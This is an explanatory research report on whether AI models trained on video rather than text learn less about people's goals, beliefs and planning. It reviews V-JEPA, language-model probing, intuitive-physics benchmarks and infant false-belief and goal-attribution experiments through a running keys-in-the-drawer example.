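# Does Training on Video Rather Than Text Change What AI Models Learn About Goals, Other Minds and Planning?

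## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Most current AI models learn by predicting hidden parts of large collections of recorded data. Developers adjust the model until its predictions improve. Chatbots learn this way mainly from written text. Other models learn from video, partly because video holds information about the physical world that is hard to put into words, as *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues. Text and video are both full of people who want things, misunderstand each other and make plans, but it is an open question whether a model learns the same things about those people from each.

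Some researchers think video teaches AI models less than text does about goals, other minds and planning. They argue that a writer can record what someone wanted or believed, while a camera records only what they did. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine drew a similar contrast in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) also comes close to this view, crediting text with conveying intent, belief and causality, and video with conveying physical regularities. But it adds that motion and interaction in video also carry behavioural, social and emotional cues, which is incompatible with the strictest form of the hypothesis.

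The hypothesis comes in three strengths, which need different evidence:

- The absolute claim: training on video yields no usable knowledge of agents, meaning people and other things that act towards ends.
- The comparative claim: training on video yields less of this knowledge than training on text at comparable scale.
- The causal claim: the modality, meaning the kind of data, produces that difference by itself.

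One sound counterexample would disprove the absolute claim, provided the model can use the knowledge. A faint trace of someone's intentions that never affects the model's predictions would not count.

Testing the comparative claim requires a common measure of scale, but there is no agreed way to equate hours of video with words of text. Model size is easier to compare, but the sizes rarely match. V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video without captions, has up to about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from over a million hours of video (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025, *V-JEPA 2*). Leading language models are far bigger, so a video model that performs worse than one of them may do so because it is smaller.

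The causal claim is the hardest to test, because text-trained and video-trained models usually differ in other ways too. They have different training objectives, and their data cover different subjects. A million tutorial clips of hands and tools contain less about jealousy than a shelf of novels, and would still contain less if they were written up as text. Some video models take instructions in text, and some models get further training afterwards. A video model can at least be trained on a similar objective to a language model's. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes a model that learns from raw video with no language. It turns frames into discrete symbols and predicts the next one, much as a language model does with words. A clean test of the causal claim would also give two models the same events, one as footage and the other as written description, and keep everything else equal.

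### How the models learn

A language model starts from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program looks up the probability that went to the token the writer actually used, and penalises the model by the negative logarithm of that number. Over a text of $T$ tokens the average penalty, or loss, is

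$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This formula doesn't mention people, so the model learns about them only where doing so helps it predict the next word, as when a story reaches "she went to get her keys and opened the". Labs then usually train the model further on example conversations and with rewards for good answers, so a chatbot's skill at reasoning about other people's minds may also come partly from this later training.

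A video encoder turns video into internal representations, long lists of numbers, and produces no video. V-JEPA 2 learns by latent prediction: it predicts a learned summary of the missing part of a clip instead of the missing pixels. The procedure in Assran and colleagues runs as follows. The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels wide, and drops some of them. The encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors. A second network, the predictor, takes these vectors together with markers for the positions of the gaps, and outputs a guess at the vector that belongs in each gap. A slowly updated copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and supplies the targets. Training minimises the absolute difference between guess and target,

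$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the clip with gaps, $y$ the full clip, $\Delta$ the markers, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $\bar{E}$ the slow copy. The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's own, and the error signal does not pass through it. Without some such precaution the encoder could give every clip the same vector and predict perfectly while learning nothing.

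Predicting summaries lets the model ignore what nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. It also means that a person's goal is worth encoding only if it helps fill in a gap. These gaps last seconds at most, because V-JEPA 2 trained on clips of 16 to 64 frames, whereas someone's mistaken belief may take minutes to form and come to light. A language model can often process the whole of such a story at once. This difference in clip length could easily be mistaken for a difference between video and text, but a longer training window could in principle remove it. The choice of footage also matters. The V-JEPA 2 team filtered its largest source, a collection of YouTube videos, to favour scenes resembling those in four datasets of human activity.

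Video generators such as Google's Veo 3.1 produce new footage, usually by diffusion. Training adds a random amount of noise to a real clip and has the network estimate that noise. A common form of the loss is $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c) \rVert^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, $x_\tau$ is the clip at noise level $\tau$, and $c$ is a numerical representation of the caption. To make a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise it estimates over many steps, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

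The term $c$ complicates any test of the hypothesis. People or language models wrote the captions, and a text-trained component usually reads them, so a generator with text conditioning is not trained purely on video. If it shows a woman walking to the right drawer, the idea may or may not have come from the text. *AcrossVAM1.0* (2026), a study of robot video prediction, points out that even when a video model is given an instruction, the motion it produces may not depend on it. To find out where the idea came from, an experimenter has to vary the prompt and the footage separately.

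Vision-language models, which take in video and answer questions in words, are further still from pure video training. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes them as models that learn to predict text and have video added afterwards. Even when the visual half was trained without captions, engineers join it to a language model and train the combined model on captions and question–answer pairs. A correct answer about someone's intentions could therefore come from the language half.

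A wrong answer from a joined model is no better as evidence of what its video half learned. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared a simple classifier applied to a V-JEPA encoder's output with a vision-language model built on the same encoder. On questions about playback speed, the classifier was right 87% of the time, while the joined model did no better than chance. The joined model did well with the same encoder once its training included questions that could be answered only from the change in the clip. The encoder's output had already contained the information, but the usual captions and questions had never required the language model to use it.

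### The keys in the drawer

This report uses one example throughout. A woman leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, someone moves them to a shelf. When she comes back for them, where does she go?

A model that used only physics would predict that the keys stay on the shelf and that the woman's body keeps moving roughly as it was, but it could predict little about her beyond the next second or so. Adding her goal helps a great deal. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) gives the example of a driver watching a pedestrian approach a crosswalk. The driver does better to infer that the person wants to cross than to work out where each leg movement will put them. But a model that combined the woman's goal with the actual position of the keys would predict that she goes to the shelf. To predict that she goes to the drawer, it would also have to take account of her belief about where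 the keys are.

The scene is a variant of the false-belief test, which is used to study theory of mind, the ability to track others' mental states. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces this line of experiments to work by Wimmer in 1983 and to the Sally-Anne test. The drawer is the right answer, but a model can also reach it without tracking beliefs, by using the rule "people go back to where they put things." A second version of the scene checks for this by having the woman watch through a window as the keys are moved. The rule still gives the drawer, but the right answer is now the keys' new location.

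| What the model takes into account | She did not see the move | She saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | No definite destination | No definite destination |
| Physics and her goal | Shelf | Shelf |
| Physics, her goal and her belief | Drawer | Shelf |
| The rule that people return to where they put things | Drawer | Drawer |

### Representing a goal, using it, having one

If a video encoder's activations differ depending on whether a woman in a video has come back for her keys or to feed the cat, the encoder represents her goal, at least in the minimal sense that its activations contain that information. The model uses the information only if its prediction of where she walks depends on it, so that changing the information inside the model changes the prediction.

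Neither of these gives the model a goal of its own. A detective can work out what a burglar wants without wanting it too. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a workable condition for having goals, which is that a system robustly adapts its behaviour across a range of environments to achieve coherent ends. That condition hardly applies to V-JEPA 2 as trained on video, because the model outputs vectors and chooses no actions. Its designers optimised it for low prediction error, but it does not follow that the model pursues that as a goal. The condition becomes relevant when someone builds an agent on top of the model, as Assran and colleagues did with a version that plans the movements of a robot arm.

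Some doubt that the condition can be checked at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that calling a system goal-directed describes only how well a formal model fits it. This is a serious objection to claims that an AI model has goals, but a much weaker one to claims that it represents the goal of the woman in the clip, because the experimenter knows what she was told to fetch.

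### Three kinds of evidence

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to a model's internal activations. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For the keys scene, researchers would stop many clips just before the woman sets off, label each with where she believes her keys are, fit the probe on some clips and test it on the rest.

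High accuracy shows that the information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it does not show that the model uses the information, and that low accuracy does not prove the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to find it. The probe may also have learned to detect something correlated with the label. For example, people in ordinary footage mostly know where their keys are, so a probe that detected only the keys' location would seem to detect beliefs very accurately until it was tested on a clip in which someone was wrong about where the keys were. A powerful enough probe can also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that score from the real one. Another is to run it on an untrained network. These checks matter for V-JEPA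 2, whose standard probe has four layers and is much more capable than a linear one.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers change those activations. They can delete the direction $w$ that a linear probe found, replacing the activation $h$ with $h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$, and check whether the model's output gets worse. Or they can copy the relevant part of the activations from one clip into another and check whether the prediction changes to match. Probes and interventions can give different results. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found late-layer activations from which a probe could easily read the count but which had no effect on the answer. It also found middle-layer activations that affected the answer but from which a probe could not easily read the count.

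Violation-of-expectation tests need no labels or fitted classifier. They come from research on infants, which *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reviews. In a classic case, babies watched a screen swing through a half-circle like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path, and the screen either stopped at the box or appeared to swing through it. The babies looked longer at the impossible swing. The effect disappeared when the box was out of the way, which supports the conclusion that the babies expected the box to stop the screen and didn't just like big swings. Margoni and colleagues stress that longer looking proves little without such controls. A null result is also hard to interpret, because a baby may have the expectation but lose track of a fast or crowded scene.

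For video models, prediction error replaces looking time. The model predicts the representation of upcoming frames, and the distance from the representation of the real ones counts as its surprise. Two clips of the keys scene would be identical until the woman returns, and the score would be

$$S = E_{\text{shelf}} - E_{\text{drawer}}.$$

A positive score means the walk to the shelf was harder to predict. That could be because the model represents her belief, or because the shelf is further away and the walk involves more movement. Filming a second pair in which she saw the keys being moved would help distinguish these explanations.

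The surprise score has problems even in physics, where researchers have used it most. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, scored pairs of possible and impossible events twice, once over the whole frame and once only where the violation was visible. For one small V-JEPA model, the two scores gave different verdicts on 28.7% of the pairs in a benchmark, so part of the measured surprise can come from areas of the frame where the violation isn't visible. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that the surprise curves for possible and impossible versions were so similar that a verdict based on their averages is highly sensitive to noise.

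It can also be hard to give the same test to models trained on different modalities. Garrido and colleagues could not compute the same score for vision-language models that output only text, so they asked those models in words which of two videos was impossible. A gap between scores from different tests is weak support for the comparative claim. A plain language model allows a closer comparison, because one can write out the keys story and compare the probabilities the model gives to "drawer" and "shelf".

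The remaining kind of evidence is what a system produces or does, such as how a generator continues a clip, how a language model finishes a story, or which action an agent picks. If the woman in the generated footage goes to the drawer when she didn't see the keys being moved and to the shelf when she did, the relevant information has reached the output, which a probe alone can't show. A failure is less informative because the generator may have lost track of the keys, as in a video described in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, where a dog runs behind a love seat and its collar vanishes. The measure can also mislead. AcrossVAM1.0 notes that a model of robot video can score competitively on whole-image metrics by copying the last frame, since most of the picture never moves.

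An agent's behaviour depends on both its goals and its abilities, which makes the two hard to tell apart by watching it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a small grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid held a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and an onlooker who saw only those runs might have concluded that it wanted keys.

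## The argument that text teaches more about minds than video

People write text on purpose, while a camera records whatever is in front of it. The case for text builds on that difference:

1. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model predicts text better if it works out the writer's beliefs and aims.
2. Video mostly records surfaces and motion, such as clouds, traffic and the folds of a coat.
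3. Training builds whatever lowers prediction error.
4. Text-trained models therefore learn more about agents than video-trained models do.

This version of the argument combines ideas from Sergey Levine and Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. Levine contrasts text with video, but in a discussion of intelligence in general, not the understanding of other people. Andreas explains what text can teach about minds and makes no claim about video.

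In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine proposes that language models gain some of the mind's abilities by copying the results of human thinking, without learning the way the mind does. If so, their success with a simple training procedure doesn't show that the brain learns by a similar one. Levine describes their training as "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People had already looked at the world, worked out how to think about it and written down their conclusions, so a language model can pick up some of those ways of thinking from the writing. A video model has to work them out from the footage, and Levine thinks this is why video prediction has so far achieved less.

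In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that text, unlike video, has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about". He gave the example of a camera pointed out of the building, showing clouds, water, cars and people. A model could get better at predicting the footage by studying how pedestrians behave in crowds or by studying the water droplets in the clouds, and someone could spend decades on the clouds without getting to the pedestrians. Levine expects robots to do better with video than passive models do, because a robot's job determines what it should look for.

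### What predicting words can teach about the writer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who wrote the text, and of people mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations affect which words the models produce.

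The reasoning starts from a simple account of how text comes about. A writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and produces an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

The model sees only $U$. But the best possible prediction of the next word $u_t$ from the words so far, $u_{<t}$, is an average over all the writers who might have produced them:

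$$p(u_t \mid u_{<t}) = \sum_{b,d} p(u_t \mid u_{<t}, b, d)\; p(b, d \mid u_{<t}).$$

The last term is an inference about the writer's mind. A model need not compute this sum explicitly, but the closer its predictions are to the best possible ones, the more it has to behave as if it did. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers believe this, so word frequencies are little help. To continue the text plausibly, the model has to predict what else someone who does believe it would believe.

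Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, a third believed another set, B, and a third believed both sets. Each article was a list of ten propositions that its author believed, with no label for the type of author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then fitted a linear probe to its activations at the fifth token. The probe identified the type of author 98% of the time, which is about the best accuracy possible. If each proposition is one token, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an ideal reader goes wrong only when an author who believes both sets happens to draw the first five propositions from the same set. This happens to one in sixteen of these authors, who are a third of the total, so the ideal reader is wrong about 2% of the time.

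The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting activations to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the text it generated was A-type.

Real text gives similar results for simple mental states. Andreas reviews a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. On film reviews, that unit alone predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was positive or negative, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. In another study, Li and colleagues changed a language model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model then never suggested pouring it out.

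Andreas counts the beaker result as evidence about beliefs, but it doesn't show whether a model can predict what the woman does in the keys scene. The representation that the beaker is empty could be the narrator's belief, a character's or nobody's. To predict that the woman goes to the drawer, a model has to track both the current facts and her outdated version of them, then base its prediction on the outdated version. Another of Andreas's examples comes closer to this. A language model was given a story about Pat, who watches a demonstration in which a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and added that this was wrong. This is a single example, and Andreas stresses that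 the evidence covers only narrow aspects of belief and desire.

### How little of the loss depends on where she goes

The keys scene illustrates how large the gap between text and video might be. The numbers are all invented, but their rough sizes are realistic.

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If a model assigns equal probability to the drawer and the shelf, the woman's choice of where to search adds exactly one bit to its loss, whether the data is text or video. Suppose the story continues "She came back and went straight to the drawer for her keys." At five bits a word, those twelve words add 60 bits to the loss. Suppose also that a four-second clip of her walk takes two million bits a second after compression.

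| Invented example | Total cost | Cost of "drawer or shelf?" | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence of twelve words | 60 bits | 1 bit | 1.7% |
| Four-second clip | 8,000,000 bits | 1 bit | 0.0000125% |

By this count, the woman's destination makes up a share of the sentence about 130,000 times as large as its share of the clip.

Her belief is worth less than her goal in both cases, because people are usually right about where their things are. If they are wrong one time in a hundred, a model that ignores beliefs can simply give the keys' real location a 99% chance. Its average cost is then

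$$-0.01\log_2 0.01 - 0.99\log_2 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

per scene, and that is the most it could save by tracking beliefs perfectly. In a comic novel, where characters might be wrong one time in five, it could save up to 0.72 bits. A shelf of comic novels therefore rewards a model for tracking beliefs far more than a collection of home videos does. But so would a collection of filmed farces.

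A model can learn from something that accounts for only a tiny share of its loss. Training changes the model's parameters according to which changes would reduce the loss, not how large the loss is. The woman's habit of going where she thinks her keys are pushes the parameters in a consistent direction, while much of the other detail in a clip is noise that no model could predict, which makes the loss large but has no consistent effect on the parameters. The noise still slows learning, because averaging over $n$ clips shrinks it only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the noise in one clip's update is a thousand times larger than the useful part, it takes about a million clips before the two are the same size.

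Many video models don't count their errors in bits anyway. Suppose a model predicts pixels under a squared-error loss and can't tell which of two equally likely pictures, $a$ or $b$, will come next. Its best guess is a blurred average of the two, and its expected error is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert a-b\rVert^2.$$

Knowing where the woman is going would remove that error entirely. The size of the error depends on how much the two pictures differ. In a close-up, her turning left or right changes most of the frame, while in a wide shot it changes a few hundred pixels. The errors also add up, because a model with no notion of a destination makes a new one each time she turns, slows down or reaches out. A model that has worked out where she is heading avoids most of them.

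Text is full of irrelevant detail too. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people, including those who had practised for an hour or two, predicted the next token worse than even small language models. Yet people write more coherent text than those models. The paper explains that a model has to use capacity on every feature that helps it predict the next token, including many that don't affect whether the text makes sense. The network trained on Amazon reviews still learned whether the reviewer liked the product, although that is only about one bit of information in a review that might take several hundred bits to encode.

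The bit count is a reason to expect video models to learn about agents more slowly, and a small model to use its capacity on other things first, but it doesn't show that video models can't learn about agents. Experiments are needed to find out how small a share is too small, which depends on the size of the model and the amount of footage.

### Filmed people have beliefs and goals as well

The claim that video records only surfaces and motion is weaker than it looks. Andreas treats an utterance as an action someone takes to communicate, and the same reasoning works for other actions. A person's beliefs and desires lead to an intention, the person acts on it by walking across the room, and a camera records the walk and its surroundings. The best possible prediction of the next frame would therefore also average over the beliefs and desires the person might have.

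The artificial encyclopedia could also be a film made up of thousands of clips of people opening boxes. Some people open only red boxes, some only blue ones, and some both. A model that inferred which kind of person a clip showed would predict the next box better, for the same reason that Andreas's network predicted the next proposition better.

But two differences favour text. First, nearly every word on a page is there because someone chose it, while most of what a camera records is there for other reasons. Second, text can explain movements that would often be ambiguous on video. A woman who walks to a drawer may believe that her keys are in it, or she may want a pen, and a written story can say which. The story also provides evidence about both the character's mind and the writer's, and the writer has usually decided that the character's reasons are worth mentioning.

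On the other hand, people film what interests them, cut out the dull parts and sometimes record actors performing a script. Someone using sign language on video is producing an utterance in Andreas's sense. Some text, such as a log of temperature readings, has very little to do with anyone's mind.

The important difference is whether people produced the data to communicate something. Most text was produced for that purpose and a lot of video wasn't, which supports the claim that typical collections of text teach a model more about minds than typical collections of video. It doesn't support the claim that text teaches more because it is text. Modality isn't the cause if temperature logs, which are text, teach a model little about minds and footage of signed conversations teaches it a lot.

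### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

In the camera example, Levine assumes that a model has to predict everything in view. This is true of a model that predicts pixels, but a latent predictor such as V-JEPA can leave the droplets in the clouds out of its summary.

Garrido and colleagues tested whether this matters for physics. They used three collections of paired videos, called IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel, in which one video of each pair shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. A pixel predictor called VideoMAEv2 and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Both language models are now well out of date.

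V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 both learned from video, so modality can't explain the difference in their results. The training objective may explain it, but Garrido and colleagues did not match the training data. They note that the result doesn't prove that pixel predictors or language models can't learn intuitive physics. They also chose the amount of preceding video that gave each model its best score on each property, so these are best-case results.

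The researchers had more control when they varied V-JEPA's own training. Changing which parts of the video they hid had little effect, and hiding random pixels lowered the IntPhys score by about five points. The choice of footage mattered much more. A model trained only on short clips of hands manipulating objects scored almost at chance, while one trained on online tutorials did well. Even a model trained repeatedly on just 128 hours of tutorials was more than 70% accurate on every property in the test. So two collections of video can differ more in what they teach a model than many people would expect video and text to differ.

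Later studies make the advantage of latent prediction look less general. *IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a harder test with realistic scenes, shadows and moving cameras, on which people scored 96%. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* found that three V-JEPA models and a pixel predictor all scored between 50% and 54% on the same test, whether they had learned from internet video or from footage from children's head cameras.

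In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark but fitted probes to the models' activations instead of measuring prediction error. They grouped the videos into scenes with two possible and two impossible clips, and counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones. A random ranking would do this one time in six. With their most powerful probe, the best pixel predictor got 74% of scenes right, V-JEPA 2 got 66%, and LTX-Video, a diffusion-based video generator, got 48%. V-JEPA 2's score varied by about twelve points between training runs of the probe, so the order of the top two is uncertain. On a second benchmark of near-identical video pairs, the original V-JEPA came first with 95%, while the same pixel predictor got 92% and LTX-Video 83%.

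These results are compatible with those of Garrido and colleagues. The pixel predictor's activations contain information about whether an event is possible, and a probe trained on examples can extract it. But the model's raw prediction error barely reflects that information, perhaps because errors about texture and lighting outweigh it. Latent prediction probably makes physical information affect the model's own predictions more, at least on easy scenes. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark and the type of probe matter much more than any simple ranking of objectives.

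*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found other advantages for latent predictors. They were much more robust to corrupted pixels than the alternatives and more sensitive to whether a video was playing forwards or backwards. But the paper compared public models trained on different data. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, 2026) isolated the effect of the training objective by training two identical encoders in a simulated control environment. The encoder trained to reconstruct pixels kept considerably more information about the physical state of the scene and was slightly better for predicting one step ahead. The latent predictor accumulated less error over many-step forecasts.

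This trade-off matters for the keys scene because latent prediction drops what the model can't predict. To a model that hasn't yet learned about goals, the woman's destination is as unpredictable as the movement of a leaf, so training might teach the encoder to leave it out of the summary. A pixel predictor can't leave it out, because it has to predict where she appears in the next frame. Experiments would have to show which effect is stronger, and tests with vanishing balls can't, because balls don't have goals or beliefs.

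### Whether the two kinds of training lead to the same place

The strongest theoretical objection to the case for text is that the kind of data a model learns from may not matter much. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, their measures of how similar things are to each other increasingly match.

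One common way to measure whether a vision model and a language model agree about which things are similar uses captioned photos. For a photo of a woman at a chest of drawers, researchers find the ten photos closest to it according to the vision model, and the ten captions closest to its caption according to the language model. The score is the fraction of photos in the first list whose captions are in the second, averaged over many photos. If two models trained on different kinds of data agree, it is probably because both kinds of data reflect the same world.

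If convergence went far enough, a large video model would represent beliefs and goals much as a language model does, and the hypothesis would be true only of smaller models. V-JEPA 2, with a billion parameters, would be one of those smaller models. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger networks score higher on the usual similarity measures just because they are larger, and that much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappears after correcting for this.

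Average agreement between vision and language models is also weak evidence that they represent minds in the same way. Two clips of a woman walking to a drawer look almost the same whether or not she knows that the keys have moved. A video model could represent the clips as nearly identical while a language model represented their written versions as very different, and the average score over thousands of photos of dogs and kitchens would hardly change. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measured how much different vision models agree about each image, and showed that choosing images by this measure changes how closely vision models match language models. An average can therefore hide large differences between images, and the models may not agree on scenes about false beliefs.

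The Gradient's 2025 essay *AGI Is Not Multimodal* challenges the argument by questioning what models learn from text. It accepts that next-token prediction produces models that seem to understand the world in a very human way, but doubts that they have learned real models of the world or that convergence is evidence of this. A language model might instead have learned many rules about which words follow which. If so, its success with written stories could make it seem to know more about the events in them than it does.

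That doubt is stronger for physics than for minds. A writer's beliefs directly affect what they write, whereas a falling cup affects text only if someone sees it and decides to write about it. Learning how people's words follow from their thoughts is therefore closer to learning about people than learning how cups appear in sentences is to learning about cups. Still, a language model could get the original keys story right using only the rule that people go back to where they put things.

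Training models on video and text together gives more direct evidence about how the two interact. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch instead of adding images to a finished language model. The models learned text by predicting the next token and images by a method closely related to diffusion. One model learned from 520 billion tokens of text alone, while others learned from the same amount of text plus about as many tokens of other data.

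The researchers compared the models by perplexity, which is $e^L$ when $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of ten corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. On held-out web text, the model also trained on raw video did slightly better than the text-only model. On a second collection of text less like the training data, all the mixed models did slightly worse than the text-only one. The model trained on text and captioned images did worst on both. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this by changing the kind of text the model was trained on.

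So video doesn't interfere with learning text. It's harder to tell whether video teaches a model anything more about people, because perplexity is averaged over all kinds of web text. As in the keys example, a large improvement in predicting what mistaken characters do could disappear in the average. The results fit the view of a Google DeepMind researcher, whom Patel quoted to Levine, that training a language model on images and video doesn't make it much better at text tasks. They also fit the view that video and text teach the same things about people, so a model trained on one learns little more from the other.

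The study isn't a pure test of video. The models received one frame per second, which loses most gestures and glances. Each frame also first went through a frozen image encoder, by default SigLIP 2, which had learned from images paired with text. The video half of the training therefore already drew on human language.

In the same study, Tong and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data within a fixed compute budget, and found that vision needs far more data than language. But video did teach the models something useful about change over time. Their ability to predict the next view after a navigation command came mostly from general training, and The Decoder reports that only 1% of the data had to come from the navigation task.

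### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Six differences can produce a gap between a text-trained model and a video-trained one even if the modality makes no difference:

- Data content. Both models should learn about the same kinds of events. Garrido and colleagues moved V-JEPA from chance to good performance by changing only the footage, so a comparison between novels and tutorials says little about text and video in general.
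- Scale. Equal computation isn't automatically fair, given that vision needs more data. Nor does more footage always help, since *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* found that the original V-JEPA nearly matched V-JEPA 2 after learning from about a tenth as much. It is better to compare the two modalities at several sizes and see whether the gap shrinks.
- Objective. A model that predicts pixels, one that predicts summaries and one that predicts discrete symbols can learn different things from the same clip. Researchers should at least try more than one objective before blaming video for a failure.
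- Text conditioning. The video model should have no text-trained parts. This rules out most video generators, and also encoders like SigLIP 2, which are easy to overlook because they take in only images.
- Human captions in the test. A language model can't watch a clip, so researchers usually give it a description that a person wrote. That person has already picked out the agents and often their aims as well, which is part of what the test is supposed to measure.
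- Later training. Andreas's story about Pat came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow people's instructions. The model trained on Amazon reviews had no such help, which makes it better evidence about text prediction alone.

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, compared video diffusion models and language models in one controlled evaluation. But it used pretrained models whose training it had not controlled, so a difference between them could come from anything in their history.

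Data content is the hardest of the six to hold fixed, because people interpret events when they write about them. "She went to the drawer for her keys" includes an interpretation of why she went. A better experiment would use three sets of training data about the same scenes: the footage, a bare written record of who moved where and when, and ordinary descriptions by people who watched. If the model trained on bare records learned more about the woman's beliefs than the model trained on footage, that would be evidence that modality matters. If only the model trained on ordinary descriptions did better than the footage model, the advantage would come from the interpretations people added.

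## Goals: inferring what an agent wants from how it moves

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting an agent's movement by the outcome it is trying to reach. For example, when someone reaches out and grasps an object, we infer that they want to do something with it, and when someone walks, we infer that they want to get somewhere (Woo, 2023, *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*).

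Two simpler abilities can look like goal attribution until something in the scene changes. One is recognising an action, which means naming what someone is doing, such as reaching. The other is extrapolating a path, which means assuming that a movement will continue as before.

Suppose the woman from the keys scene sits at a table with her keys on the left and her sunglasses on the right. She reaches left several times and picks up the keys each time. Then, while she watches, someone swaps the two objects, and she reaches again. She knows where everything is, so her beliefs make no difference.

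| What the observer relies on | Prediction after the swap |
|---|---|
| Recognising the action | She will reach for something |
| Extrapolating the path | She will reach left, towards the sunglasses |
| Attributing a goal | She will reach right, towards the keys |

Before the swap, extrapolation and goal attribution both predict a reach to the left. They also agree in most footage, because people rarely rearrange the objects on a table between reaches. A video model could therefore make good predictions for a long time without learning anything about goals.

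Knowing the goal also helps to predict the route. If a vase stands in front of the keys, the woman will reach around it, and if someone takes the vase away, she will reach straight for the keys. A model that only extrapolated from her earlier movements would predict the same detour again.

### What infants expect

Developmental psychologists have used both kinds of change to test babies. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known swap experiment, which Woodward published in 1998. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand repeatedly reach for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. They did so even though the reach to the left was the more familiar movement, so they had apparently connected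 the hand with the ball rather than with the left side.

The infants might have connected any moving thing with whatever it touched, so Woodward checked this with a mechanical claw. Five-month-olds expected a hand to keep reaching for the same object but had no such expectation about the claw, according to *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024).

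In 1995, Gergely and colleagues tested infants' expectations about routes. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times. Other infants, who had watched the circle jump with no obstacle from the start, showed no clear expectation afterwards, so it is unlikely that babies simply find jumps interesting.

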